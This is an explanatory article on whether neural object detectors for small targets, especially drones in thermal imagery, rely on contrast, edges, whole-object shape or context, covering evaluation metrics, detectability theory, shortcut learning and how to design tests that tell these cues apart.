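# Do object detectors trained on small targets rely on contrast and edges or on whole-object shape?

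## Object detectors, small targets and the cues in an image

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds objects of given kinds in an image and marks where each one is. Detectors help cars spot pedestrians, and they find ships in satellite images and drones near airports. A distant object may cover only a few pixels, and detecting such small targets is now a research field with its own datasets and measures of difficulty.

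Suppose a camera on the ground is watching a drone that appears 12 pixels across. The detector finds the drone in every frame while it hovers against a clear sky, but loses it when it descends in front of trees, even though it is still 12 pixels across and a person watching the screen can still see it. Such failures happen in practice. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested detectors from the widely used YOLO family on thermal video. In the mountain scenes, the detectors found drones more reliably against open sky than against forested slopes.

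The detector may have learned to find any small patch that is darker or brighter than its surroundings, in which case the trees hid the difference. It may have learned the shape of a drone, a body with arms, in which case the branches broke up the outline. Or it may have learned that drones have blank sky around them. All three explanations fit a detector that finds the drone against sky and misses it against trees, but they lead to different predictions for a bird, a balloon or a drone painted white. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary, and several of the terms have more than one meaning in the literature.

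### What a detector puts out, and how people score it

For every object it reports, a detector gives a box (position, width and height), a class such as "drone", and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. The user picks a confidence threshold and ignores everything below it. Work on this subject also often involves two related kinds of network, image classifiers, which give one label for a whole picture and no position, and segmentation networks, which label individual pixels. Much infrared small-target work uses segmentation.

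Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A small position error lowers the IoU much more for small boxes than for large ones. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection*, show that a shift of 6 pixels sideways and 6 down leaves a 70×70 box with an IoU of 71.8%, but a 20×20 box with only 32.5%. For the 12-pixel drone, a shift of 3 pixels each way lowers the IoU to 81/207, or 0.39. An evaluator who requires 0.5 counts this as both a miss and a false detection, although the detector plainly responded to the drone. Anyone who wants to know what a detector responds to should therefore look at results under both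 loose and strict overlap requirements.

With the overlap requirement fixed, two rates follow:

miss rate = missed targets / all real targets

false discovery rate = false detections / all detections

If a set of images holds 100 drones and the detector reports 80 boxes, of which 60 match a drone, the miss rate is 40/100 = 0.40 and the false discovery rate is 20/80 = 0.25. Infrared papers more often give a probability of detection, which is one minus the miss rate. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reports that these papers usually pair it with a false-alarm rate, which is the area of the false detections divided by the number of pixels in the image. That rate comes out in millionths and is not directly comparable with a false discovery rate.

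All these rates depend on the confidence threshold, so average precision (AP) is used to summarize performance across thresholds. The evaluator ranks all detections from most to least confident and, after each one, computes the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real targets found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean AP over classes. In the notation of *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), mAP@50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

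A detector can have a respectable AP and still miss many targets. The largest YOLOv8 network that Lenhard and colleagues trained had an mAP of 0.747 at an IoU of 0.25, but it missed 53.7% of the drones at a confidence threshold of 0.25. It did predict boxes for many of the missed drones, but with confidence too low to pass the threshold. Those boxes still count toward AP. A smaller version of the same network had a lower mAP, 0.648, but missed only 41.9% of the drones. Its false discovery rate was 36.7%, compared with 3.0% for the largest network. Lenhard and colleagues attribute this to a more permissive operating point. A claim that one detector misses fewer faint targets than another therefore means little without the false discovery rates of both.

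### Size in the image and size in the network

The definition of "small" also varies. COCO, a standard benchmark for general detectors, defines a small object as one with an area of up to 1,024 pixels (32×32). The infrared field uses the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers' limit of 9×9 pixels. Some researchers instead use the object's share of the image. Bouwmans and colleagues mention a limit of 0.12% from 2003, which is about 79 pixels in a 256×256 image and about 393 in a 640×512 image, a common thermal format. The drone in the example has a box of 144 pixels, so it is small by COCO's definition, too large for the 9×9 rule, and small by the 0.12% rule only in the larger of those two images.

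A convolutional detector represents the target at a lower resolution than the image does. It turns the image into a series of feature maps, grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing a region of the image. The stride of a map is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring cells, so a map with stride 8 has one cell for every 8×8 block of pixels. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that YOLOv10n, a small detector, takes a 640×640 input and works from maps with strides of 8, 16 and 32, which measure 80×80, 40×40 and 20×20 cells. The number of cells a target spans is its width divided by the stride, so the 12-pixel drone spans 1.5 cells on the finest of these maps and less than one on the others.

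This is normal in drone detection. Chen, Sa and colleagues (2026) say in *SDD-YOLO* that drones more than 100 metres from a ground camera are usually smaller than 16×16 pixels, so they span less than two cells at stride 8. Their detector adds a feature map with stride 4, on which a 12-pixel drone would span three cells.

A span of 1.5 cells is one reason to suspect that small targets push a detector towards relying on contrast, but it does not prove that shape is lost. The list of numbers in a cell can describe detail finer than the cell, and it is computed from a patch of image much wider than 8 pixels, which includes the target's surroundings. The number of cells a target spans also depends on its size at the network's input, which can be smaller than its size on the camera. If software shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 before detection, a 12-pixel drone becomes 4 pixels, or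 half a cell.

### Contrast and clutter

Contrast is the brightness difference between a target and its immediate surroundings, divided by a reference brightness. Weber contrast takes the background itself as the reference:

Weber contrast = (target brightness − background brightness) / background brightness

If a drone has a mean brightness of 90 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the sky behind it has a mean brightness of 120, the contrast is (90 − 120)/120 = −0.25. The sign gives the polarity, which is negative here because the target is darker than its background. According to *Choosing the Optimal Spatial Domain Measure of Enhancement for Mammogram Images*, this formula is usually used for a small feature on a large uniform background. That describes a drone in a clear sky fairly well, but it is a poor description of a drone in front of trees.

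Foliage varies from pixel to pixel, and the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR) takes this into account:

SCR = (mean target brightness − mean background brightness) / standard deviation of the background

The background's mean and standard deviation are measured in a window around the target. If the sky has a standard deviation of 3, the drone's signal-to-clutter ratio is −30/3 = −10. Against trees with a mean brightness of 80 and a standard deviation of 20, the same drone has a Weber contrast of +0.125, which is half as large as against the sky and opposite in sign. Its signal-to-clutter ratio is 10/20 = 0.5, a twentieth as large. Infrared researchers commonly call a target dim when the absolute value of this ratio is below 3, though Bouwmans and colleagues note that the field has no agreed figure.

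The ratio for a given image also depends on the size of the window around the target and on whether the background includes the target's pixels. *Noise-Robust Box-Supervised Infrared Small Target Detection via Physics-Inspired Soft Label Optimization* (2026) compares windows expanded by factors of 1.5 to 3.5. Factors up to 2.5 separated three infrared datasets poorly, and the differences between the datasets became stable only at 3 and above. The paper excludes the target's pixels from the background because a bright target would otherwise inflate the background statistics and appear fainter than it is.

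The meaning of the related term "signal-to-noise ratio" varies between papers, so its definition needs checking each time. *SCR-Guided Difficulty-Aware Optimization for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) uses it to compare the target with sensor noise, whereas Bouwmans and colleagues use it for a version of the signal-to-clutter ratio computed over the whole image.

Contrast figures can mislead in thermal images because the camera typically compresses sensor values of 12 to 16 bits into 256 brightness levels, and automatic gain control changes the mapping from frame to frame. Adding 50 to every pixel of the sky image above weakens the Weber contrast from −0.25 to −0.18 but leaves the signal-to-clutter ratio at −10. Nonlinear mappings such as histogram equalisation, which spreads brightness values more evenly over the available range, can change both. Contrast figures therefore help explain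 a detector's behaviour only if they are measured on the image that the detector received.

### Edge, texture, shape and context in one drone

Let the drone be 36 centimetres wide, so that each of its 12 pixels covers 3 centimetres.

An edge is a sharp, local change in brightness. Edges occur where the dark underside of the drone meets the sky, but also where a twig crosses a gap in the leaves and along the rim of a cloud, so an edge need not belong to any object's outline.

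Texture is the repeated fine pattern on a surface, regardless of its outline. On the drone it might be the weave of the carbon-fibre arms or the slots of a cooling vent, but neither is visible at 3 centimetres per pixel. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* states that the 16 pixels of a 4×4 object carry almost no texture that could help distinguish it from other things. Small-target papers still use the word, often to describe the background. The texture differences that Bouwmans and colleagues list as useful are those between smooth sky or flat ground and busier vegetation and buildings.

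Whole-object shape is the arrangement of an object's parts and outline, such as a central body with four arms reaching outwards and a rotor at the end of each. An arm 3 centimetres thick is one pixel wide here. The arrangement may just be visible at 12 pixels but can hardly be visible at 4. The literature is inconsistent about how much shape small targets have. Bouwmans and colleagues describe them as bright spots "with distinct shapes and sizes" but soon after list "shapeless" among their characteristics.

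Context is image content outside the object that helps predict its presence or class. For the drone, this could be the empty sky around it or its height above the skyline.

Edges and shape are easy to confuse because an outline is made of edges. A detector that uses the drone's shape must respond to edges, but even strong evidence that a detector responds to edges doesn't show that it uses their arrangement. For example, a detector that fires whenever it finds two short steps in brightness a few pixels apart would find the drone, but also birds, twigs and scratches on the lens. Blurring the drone's boundary makes this detector fail, but it has the same effect on one that has learned the body and the four arms, so the blur can't distinguish between them. Contrast is also hard to separate from edges and shape, since the edge between drone and sky is only as strong as the brightness difference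 across it. If the drone and its background are evenly lit, reducing that difference to zero removes the outline too.

### Encoding, reliance and fault

People who say a detector "uses" contrast may mean that the network encodes it, that the output depends on it, or that the detector has learned the wrong thing. These claims need different evidence.

A network encodes a cue if someone can recover the cue from its internal activations. For example, a simple classifier trained on a detector's feature maps might distinguish dark drones from bright ones nearly every time. This would be unsurprising, because the input contains the brightness values. It would also not show whether changing a drone from dark to bright affects the detector's confidence, because later layers can ignore information that earlier layers carry.

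Cue reliance is the degree to which a detector's output changes when someone alters one cue and holds the others fixed. It is specific to particular images and a particular range of the cue. Holding the other cues fixed is difficult. Lenhard and colleagues show something close to a natural experiment, in which the contrast of a whole thermal image shifts abruptly from one frame to the next and a detector loses a drone that stays visible. Position, size and scenery hardly change between neighbouring frames, so the contrast shift is the likely cause. But the shift altered the drone's edges as well as its brightness, so it does not isolate one cue, and the example is a single sequence.

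A test that finds no change can also mislead. If a dark patch and a blank surrounding sky are each enough for a detection, removing only one of them changes nothing, and a tester who never removes both together will wrongly conclude that the detector relies on neither.

Whether relying on contrast is a fault depends on the detector's job. A detector that monitors an empty stretch of sky and passes everything it finds to a human operator can rely on contrast and do well. That reliance becomes a fault when drones fly in front of trees, or when birds share the sky and false alarms have serious consequences. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails in conditions where the detector is meant to work, so a cue may be a shortcut in only some deployments.

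On-screen text is a likely shortcut. Many thermal recordings carry timestamps or compass headings, and Lenhard and colleagues warn that such overlays can encourage shortcut learning. In one of their images, isolated characters set off false detections next to a correctly detected drone. They interpret this as a sign that the detector relies on the overlay, but they do not report erasing the characters and running the detector again, which would test this directly.

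Shape can also be a shortcut. A detector trained only on four-armed drones may miss a fixed-wing drone because it has learned the four-armed layout so thoroughly.

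## Why training on small targets may favour contrast and edges

As a target shrinks, noise makes its shape unrecognisable while the target itself is still detectable. This is one reason to expect detectors trained on small targets to rely on contrast.

### Presence and shape in noise

Suppose a detector is given a target's exact appearance and possible location, and only has to decide whether the target is there. Let s be the list of brightness differences between the target and its background, one for each pixel. White noise adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ to every pixel. According to *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, the best rule is to compare a weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold. In white noise the weights are the values of s, so the pixels where the target differs most from its background count most.

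If the detector first subtracts the background's mean brightness, the sum averages zero when there is no target. When there is one, it averages the sum of the squares of s, written ‖s‖². Each pixel's noise enters the sum multiplied by its weight, and since independent variances add, the sum has a standard deviation of σ‖s‖. Detectability is the gap between the two averages divided by this spread:

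detectability of a target = ‖s‖² / (σ‖s‖) = ‖s‖ / σ

When the task is to tell a drone (s1) from a bird (s2), pixels where the two look alike are no help. The best weights are now the differences s1 − s2, and the same steps give

detectability of the difference = ‖s1 − s2‖ / σ

*Defining metrics of visual acuity from theoretical models of observers* (Leroux, Leahy and colleagues, 2024) derives this second formula for letters on an eye chart. Replacing one of the letters with a blank gives the first formula.

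A drone that covers 64 pixels, each 6 grey levels brighter than the background, in noise of 8 grey levels, has a detectability of 6 × √64 / 8 = 6.0. If a bird of the same size and brightness differs from the drone in 10 pixels, the detectability of the difference is 6 × √10 / 8, or about 2.4. At twice the distance, the drone covers 16 pixels and differs from the bird in an area of 2.5 pixels. The error rates in the table assume that both alternatives are equally likely, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

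| Target area | Is anything there? | Drone or bird? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 6.0 (0.1% errors) | 2.4 (12% errors) |
| 16 pixels | 3.0 (7% errors) | 1.2 (28% errors) |

Both values halve, but the one for shape starts lower and so becomes useless first. How much lower it starts depends on the assumption that the bird and the drone differ in 10 pixels. If the bird had its wings spread and differed from the drone in 30 pixels, the detectability at the larger size would be 4.1. Blur makes the decline steeper. Leroux and colleagues show that when letters are small enough relative to the blur, detectability falls in proportion to their area rather than its square root, so quartering the area quarters the detectability.

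Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, tested whether a network can get close to these limits. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to detect whether a known pattern was present in simulated camera images with photon noise. For disks, its sensitivity rose roughly with the square root of the area, as the formula predicts, and nearly matched the best possible performance. For faces, it fell only about 6% short. It fell 70% short for a smooth wave pattern with scrambled pixels, although scrambling does not change the best possible performance. A convolutional network can therefore use nearly all the evidence for an organised form, and nothing in its design restricts it to blobs. But the faces were not small targets, the task was only to detect whether a face was present, and the network needed 100,000 to 300,000 training images to reach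 its best performance.

A detector also has to search, which changes the comparison between presence and shape. When Reith and Wandell let a pattern appear in any of 16 places instead of one, the sensitivity of both the network and the ideal rule fell by about half. A thermal frame of 640×512 pixels has 327,680 places to look. If each counts as a separate test, which overstates the number somewhat, a threshold 4.5 standard deviations above the background average produces about one false alarm per frame. The 64-pixel drone passes this threshold 93% of the time, but the 16-pixel drone passes only 7%. At sizes where the drone and the bird are hard to tell apart, both are also hard to find, so the range of sizes at which a detector could find targets reliably but learn nothing from their shape is narrower than the table suggests.

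A detector can perform well without any knowledge of shape if it pools brightness over an area of the right size. van Rheenen and Thomassen (2020), in *Detection*, studied infrared recordings of a small vessel sailing away until it disappeared. They used a simple rule, not a neural network, to find the brightest square block of pixels, and varied the block's size. As the block grew, the detection range first increased and then decreased. The formula explains why. For a 4×4 target with the brightness and noise used above, a single pixel has a detectability of 0.75, a 2×2 block 1.5 and a 4×4 block 3.0, because averaging more target pixels reduces the noise. An 8×8 block drops back to 1.5 because three-quarters of it is background. In the special case of a square target, this rule needs only the target's size to reach the optimum.

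These examples use very faint targets, with a signal-to-clutter ratio of 0.75, but common infrared datasets are easier. *Exploiting Gaussian Agnostic Representation Learning with Diffusion Priors* (2025) reports an average ratio of 6.24 for SIRST and 1.83 for NUDT-SIRST, two datasets in which over 90% of targets cover less than 0.15% of the image. If the background behaved like white noise, a difference of 2.5 pixels would have a detectability of 9.9 at the SIRST average and 2.9 at the NUDT-SIRST average. Random noise would then not prevent a detector from using shape in SIRST, even for 16-pixel targets.

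Real backgrounds are not white noise. *SCR-Guided Difficulty-Aware Optimization for Infrared Small Target Detection* identifies structured clutter as the main difficulty in most infrared scenes, and a bright leaf can match a target's brightness and size. Neighbouring background pixels also tend to have similar values, and *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* notes that matching a template to the target therefore misses some of the information in natural images. The best weights for correlated noise account for these correlations. When the background varies smoothly, as in soft cloud, they subtract the surroundings and give extra weight to sharp changes. This is a reason to favour edges even for a detector that makes perfect use of its data. The same weighting also helps with shape, since the differences between a drone and a bird are fine details.

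### What the layers can combine

The network may lose shape information even if the image contains usable shape. Each feature-map cell draws on a patch of the image, called its receptive field, which grows with every layer. Three 3×3 convolutions that each halve the resolution produce a stride of 8 and a receptive field of 15×15 pixels. The box around a 12-pixel drone fills 64% of that field. One more 3×3 convolution at that resolution widens the field to 31×31, of which the box fills 15%, and another widens it to 47×47, of which the box fills 7%.

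A network needs several layers to recognise an arrangement of parts, because later layers combine the edges that earlier ones respond to. Shallow feature maps keep fine detail, but few layers have combined it by that point. In deep maps, after many layers of combination, a small target shares a cell with a large area of background.

Both shallow and deep layers can cause problems for small-object detectors. *CEM-FBGTinyDet* (2025) reports that shallow features contain fine spatial detail but are poor at capturing distinctive patterns in objects under 16×16 pixels. *Using Cross-Domain Detection Loss to Infer Multi-Scale Information* (2025), a paper on tracking people's heads, attributes the poor results of a detector with three map resolutions to large receptive fields, and adds a fourth, finer resolution. Other designs remove deep layers. According to *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026), this weakens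 the links between distant parts of the image, and merging maps of different resolutions is not guaranteed to restore them.

An experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection*, suggests that a direct route from shallow layers to the output can make small-target detectors less accurate. Their initial infrared video detector had an mAP@50 of 71.55% on the difficult IRDST dataset. Adding a branch from an early high-resolution map lowered the score to 67.67%. They then kept the branch but blocked its training signal from reaching the early layers, so the output could still use those layers' features but training through the branch could not change them. The score rose to 72.31%.

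Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcut learning, in which the early layers come to respond to simple patterns specific to the training videos. The unblocked branch mainly added false detections, which fits this explanation. It reduced precision by 4.5 percentage points compared with the original detector, but recall by less than one. However, the researchers did not test which patterns were responsible by altering contrast, edges or shape. The harm also depended on how the maps were merged. With a better merging method, the unblocked branch scored 81.40% and the blocked one 82.86%, both far above the original detector.

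A network's architecture can also favour a particular cue. *Gradient-Guided Learning Network for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) builds edge information into its network and cites earlier networks built around local contrast, while Bouwmans and colleagues describe others that train for shape. None of these designs determines which cue a network will use when several are available.

### What training rewards

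Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, so once one cue gives the right answer on most examples, few errors remain to drive the learning of another. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a clear case of this in networks trained on texture-heavy images. Any image is a sum of smooth patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). The networks learned from a few low frequencies, although the many high frequencies predicted the labels better. They could learn from the high frequencies when the low ones no longer competed. In an image of a small drone, the dark or bright blob is the smoother part and the arms are the finer part.

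Detectors may also learn contrast before shape because neural networks tend to learn simple statistics first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks first used simple statistics, such as each class's average image and the way pairs of pixels vary together, and only later used more complex structure. If drones are always darker than the sky, the average drone patch differs from the average empty patch by a dark blob. If half the drones are darker than the background and half are equally brighter, the blobs cancel in the average, and the simplest useful statistic becomes the amount of brightness variation in the patch.

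What a network learns first does not determine what it uses at the end of training, though. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested classifiers on artificial images that matched the training data only in simple statistics. The networks classified these images well early in training but later lost that ability, which suggests that more complex structure had become important to their decisions. In simulations with a two-layer network, *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) found long periods without improvement before the network learned each additional kind of structure. If a developer stops training a detector during such a period, the detector might continue to rely on contrast.

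Networks may also learn a cue without using it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020), who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that either half was enough to identify the class. Swapping the photograph did not change the networks' predictions. The 2026 paper found that the strongest components such networks had learned did respond to the photographs.

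The simplest cue can be whatever sets a class apart, even if that is neither contrast nor a low frequency. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, created four sets of 32×32 synthetic images with four classes each. In each set, one class contained frequencies from only a single band, and the band differed between sets. ResNet-18 classifiers learned this class first every time, including when it contained only the highest frequencies.

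They then looked for shortcuts in classifiers of ordinary photographs. For each of ten classes, they removed one frequency at a time, measured how much the classifier's error increased, and kept only the most important 5% of frequencies. ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras from these frequencies. It also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras when they were reduced to the same frequencies, so the frequencies were pushing it towards "zebra" whatever the animal, which Wang and colleagues call a texture-based shortcut. They then made texture unreliable by retraining the network with additional images whose textures they had replaced, and this led it to a crude shape-based shortcut for Siamese cats. Using the top 5% of frequencies, the retrained network recognised 98% of the cats but also labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats.

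These were image classifiers working with large objects, whereas a detector must also separate targets from background. Still, the results imply that the simplest cue depends on the training set. Contrast is the simplest cue if every training drone is a compact dark patch in a clear sky. But if the drones appear among leaves and birds, sometimes darker than the background and sometimes brighter, and always have four arms, some part of the four-arm layout may be a simpler cue.

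A network trained on one class with few look-alikes gains little accuracy by using more than contrast. In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 drones and 20 birds, all dark patches in a clear sky, a detector that reports every dark patch has a false discovery rate of 20/1,020, or 2%. A perfect learner that minimised total errors could do slightly better with 64-pixel targets, where the detectability of the difference between drones and birds is 2.4. It would reject about 6 of the birds but also about 2 drones. With 16-pixel targets it would reject practically no birds, because drones outnumber birds 50 to 1 and the faint evidence from shape almost never outweighs those odds. Ignoring shape is then the right solution for this training set, but the detector would fail badly at a site with as many birds as drones.

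Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a general version of this trade-off. In their theory, a learner moves from a simple cue to a more complex one only when the improvement in its predictions justifies the extra complexity. More training data makes the move more likely, since a small improvement per example adds up. Another 100,000 frames with the same ratio of drones to birds should make the drone detector somewhat more likely to use shape, but frames with more birds would directly increase how much shape improves its predictions.

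### Birds, aircraft and surroundings

Many drone datasets contain look-alikes. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) says that birds are commonly used as negative examples and that including birds, aeroplanes and helicopters improves detectors. The Drone-vs-Bird challenge dataset has 77 training videos, and most of its labelled drones are smaller than 32×32 pixels. According to *SynDroneVision* (2024), its birds are unlabelled. A detector trained on it in the usual way is still penalised for reporting them as drones, because anything without a label counts as background. One entry in the 2025 challenge, *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025), pasted extra drones and birds into the training images and finished in the top three.

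When the training data includes birds, a network can't identify drones by contrast alone, but it may still not learn whole-object shape. The birds might be paler than the drones, fly in flocks or have softer edges, and any of these differences would be a simpler way to separate the two than the layout of arms and rotors. *SimD3* (2026), a synthetic dataset, varies the birds' distances, heights and trajectories, which should make at least some of these accidental differences less useful.

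*UAV-DETR* (2026) reports that its drone detector usually tells birds from drones, but sometimes mistakes a bird for a drone when their forms are very similar and a real drone is close by. The detector also misses small drones that blend into the façades of city buildings. The confusion with birds suggests that it makes some use of form. The missed drones suggest that it also makes some use of contrast, although blending in hides a drone's outline too.

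Context might matter more than either contrast and edges or whole-object shape. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, explains that small objects provide few pixels to extract features from, and that their surroundings can supply more evidence. The receptive fields calculated above are large enough to take in plenty of those surroundings. There is also some evidence that networks favour large, obvious sources of variation. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), classifiers of coloured digits readily learned to use colour, which accounted for more of the variation between images than shape did. A 12-pixel drone covers 0.04% of a 640×512 frame, so nearly all the variation lies in the background.

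However, context is more limited in detection than in classification. A blue sky may suggest that there is a drone somewhere in the picture, but not where, because every empty patch of sky has the same surroundings. Something at the drone's own position must set it apart, and contrast is the simplest candidate. Context is therefore more likely to change how much contrast the detector needs than to replace contrast. For example, the detector might need less contrast to report a dark patch above the skyline than one among trees.

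### A shortcut or the only information available

A detector may rely on contrast because it has learned a shortcut that ignores useful shape, or because the image contains no useful shape. Better training data can help in the first case, but it cannot restore shape that is missing from the image.

The worked example suggests how to tell whether a detector is failing to use information in the images or the images contain too little. Suppose a detector labels every target as a drone in a test with equal numbers of drones and birds, so it is right half the time. At 64 pixels the best possible rule would be right 88% of the time, so the detector is failing to use available information. The limit falls to 72% at 16 pixels and approaches 50% at still smaller sizes, where the images contain almost no information for separating drones from birds. A real test would need an estimate of the limit for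 real images, perhaps from human observers or from a second detector trained on balanced sets of drones and birds. Neither gives a strict upper bound, but if either does much better than the first detector on the same images, those images contained information that the first detector didn't use.

A detector that has learned a shortcut may also use other information. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) extended the search for frequency shortcuts to classifiers with 1,000 classes. For "window screen", ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete images but 94% of images reduced to about 5% of their frequencies, so the removed frequencies had been hindering recognition. A compact transformer also had strong shortcuts, but for the classes with the strongest ones it did better on complete images than on reduced ones, which means it was using other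 information too. The shortcuts did not visibly harm performance on images with noise, blur or weather effects, which kept most of their texture, but did harm it on drawings and cartoons, where the texture was missing or different.

For small targets, the equivalent risk is that the test set has the same contrast as the training set. A detector that relies on contrast would score well on new footage of dark drones in clear skies, whether or not the drones' shapes were discernible.

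If the image itself limits how well a detector can tell a drone from a bird, the detector needs more information about each target. In the white-noise model, averaging four aligned frames with independent noise halves σ. This raises the drone-or-bird detectability of the 16-pixel target from 1.2 to 2.4, matching the 64-pixel target in a single frame. Moving clutter and imperfect alignment would reduce the gain. Training on more images of 16-pixel drones with the same noise would not raise the single-frame limit above 1.2.

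## What each kind of cue reliance predicts across viewing conditions

When a detector misses a drone in front of trees, a tester can attribute the failure to contrast, shape or context. To find out which explanation is right, the tester has to write down what each one predicts for new images before running the detector on them.

### Writing predictions that can fail

The claim "this detector relies on contrast" is too vague to test. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) show how to strengthen such a claim. They start from the statement that neurons selective for one feature are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no result could refute because "foundation" has no definite meaning. In their strongest version, they specify an experiment (silencing those neurons), predict how the loss of accuracy will vary, and state what a rival explanation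 would predict for the same network.

If the drone detector relies on contrast, it should miss more drones when contrast falls. This prediction could turn out false, but it is weak because a detector that relies on shape would probably miss more drones too. A stronger prediction is that scrambling the drone's outline without changing its contrast will lower the detection rate by at most 20 percentage points if the detector relies on contrast, and by at least 40 if it relies on shape.

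*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends checking whether any other plausible mechanism predicts the same result. It also suggests trying a test on a system whose design is known. For small targets, that system could be a short program that reports every patch much brighter or darker than its surroundings. A test that does not identify this program as contrast-reliant is flawed.

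### Four idealised detectors

Real networks probably mix cues, but predictions are easier to derive for detectors that use only one.

The contrast detector compares the mean brightness of each drone-sized patch with its immediate surroundings, and reports the patch if the difference is large enough. A signed version accepts only dark patches or only bright ones, while an unsigned version accepts both. Non-neural infrared methods include both kinds. According to *Paying more attention to local contrast* (2024), the Local Contrast Measure of 2013 was limited to bright targets, and a 2016 successor also enhances dark ones. Bouwmans and colleagues describe another method that accepts only targets brighter than the background, on the grounds that small infrared targets always are.

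The local-edge detector counts short, sharp steps in brightness inside a drone-sized window, however they are arranged. The shape detector responds to a body with four arms, whether lighter or darker than the background, as long as there is enough contrast for that layout to stand out from the noise.

The context detector needs only a slight irregularity to mark a position, then uses the surroundings to decide whether to report it. It reports an irregularity in open sky and rejects one among trees. Context has its own column because recognizing small objects may depend on it heavily. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested ten networks on image retrieval (finding pictures that match a query) with everything except the object removed. The networks kept 4–33% of their performance for the smallest third of objects and 47–98% for the largest third. However, these networks were not detectors,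 and "small" was relative to the other objects in the set.

In the table below, only the named condition changes. When contrast falls, the target becomes fainter, but a person can still make out its arms. When a change affects only the target, false alarms elsewhere in the image stay the same, so the table gives only misses.

| Change | Contrast detector | Local-edge detector | Shape detector | Context detector |
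|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target contrast falls | Misses rise steeply | Misses rise steeply | Few extra misses | Few extra misses |
| Target polarity reverses | Nearly all missed if signed; no change if unsigned | Nearly all missed if signed; no change if unsigned | No change | No change |
| Whole image blurs | Some extra misses; fewer alarms on fine clutter | Misses rise steeply; fewer alarms | Misses rise steeply once the arms merge; few alarms | Little change in either |
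| Background becomes cluttered | Few extra misses; many alarms on compact patches | Few extra misses; many alarms on twigs and roof lines | Misses where clutter breaks the outline; few alarms | Many misses; few alarms in the clutter |
| Outline scrambled at constant contrast | No change | Little change if the edges survive | Nearly all missed | No change |
| Shapeless blob of equal contrast appears | Alarm | Alarm if the blob's boundary is sharp | No alarm | Alarm in open sky, none among trees |

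Several of these changes separate the detectors less well than the table suggests. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) notes that a polarity-reversed (negative) image keeps its edges and structure and usually looks like the same object to people. A detector that misses every reversed drone is therefore not the idealised shape detector, but it could still use shape if it has learned the layout of four dark arms and not of four bright ones. If reversal did not affect detection, the result would be equally hard to interpret, because an unsigned contrast detector, a shape detector and a context detector all predict it.

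Blur weakens every cue that belongs to the target. Suppose the 12-pixel drone has a body 4 pixels across and arms 1 pixel wide. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels leaves an arm with about 20% of its contrast and the centre of the body with about 47%. The arms fade more, but a detector that relies on contrast could also miss the drone. Even in photographs of much larger objects, blur damages more than fine detail. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) applied a blur of the same width to 224×224 images to suppress texture. The texture score fell to 35% of its original value, but the shape score also fell to 66%.

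In clutter, false alarms can be more informative than misses. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) compared classical blob detection with a trained detector on tiny birds near wind turbines. Recall was similar, at 59.3% for blob detection and 62.4% for the trained detector, but blob detection also reported many noisy image patches, and the trained detector had far fewer false alarms. This difference shows that the trained detector used something beyond the blob rule, but it doesn't show that the detector used shape.

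The position of false alarms also hints at which cue a detector relies on. *Attentional Local Contrast Networks for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2020) notes that background objects can have higher measured contrast than the target, so a detector that relies on contrast should report the highest-contrast compact patches first. Alarms along edges are harder to attribute, because a method that does not look for edges can also produce them. The infrared patch-image model is one such method, which splits an image into a repetitive background and a few outliers without using a neural network. Bouwmans and colleagues report that it either suppresses dim targets or keeps strong background edges.

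Looking at the false alarms in the photographs may not reveal what caused them. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) examined a general object detector that used the directions of local edges. Its most confident false alarms were hard to explain from the photographs, but they looked very much like real objects when the researchers turned the detector's features back into pictures.

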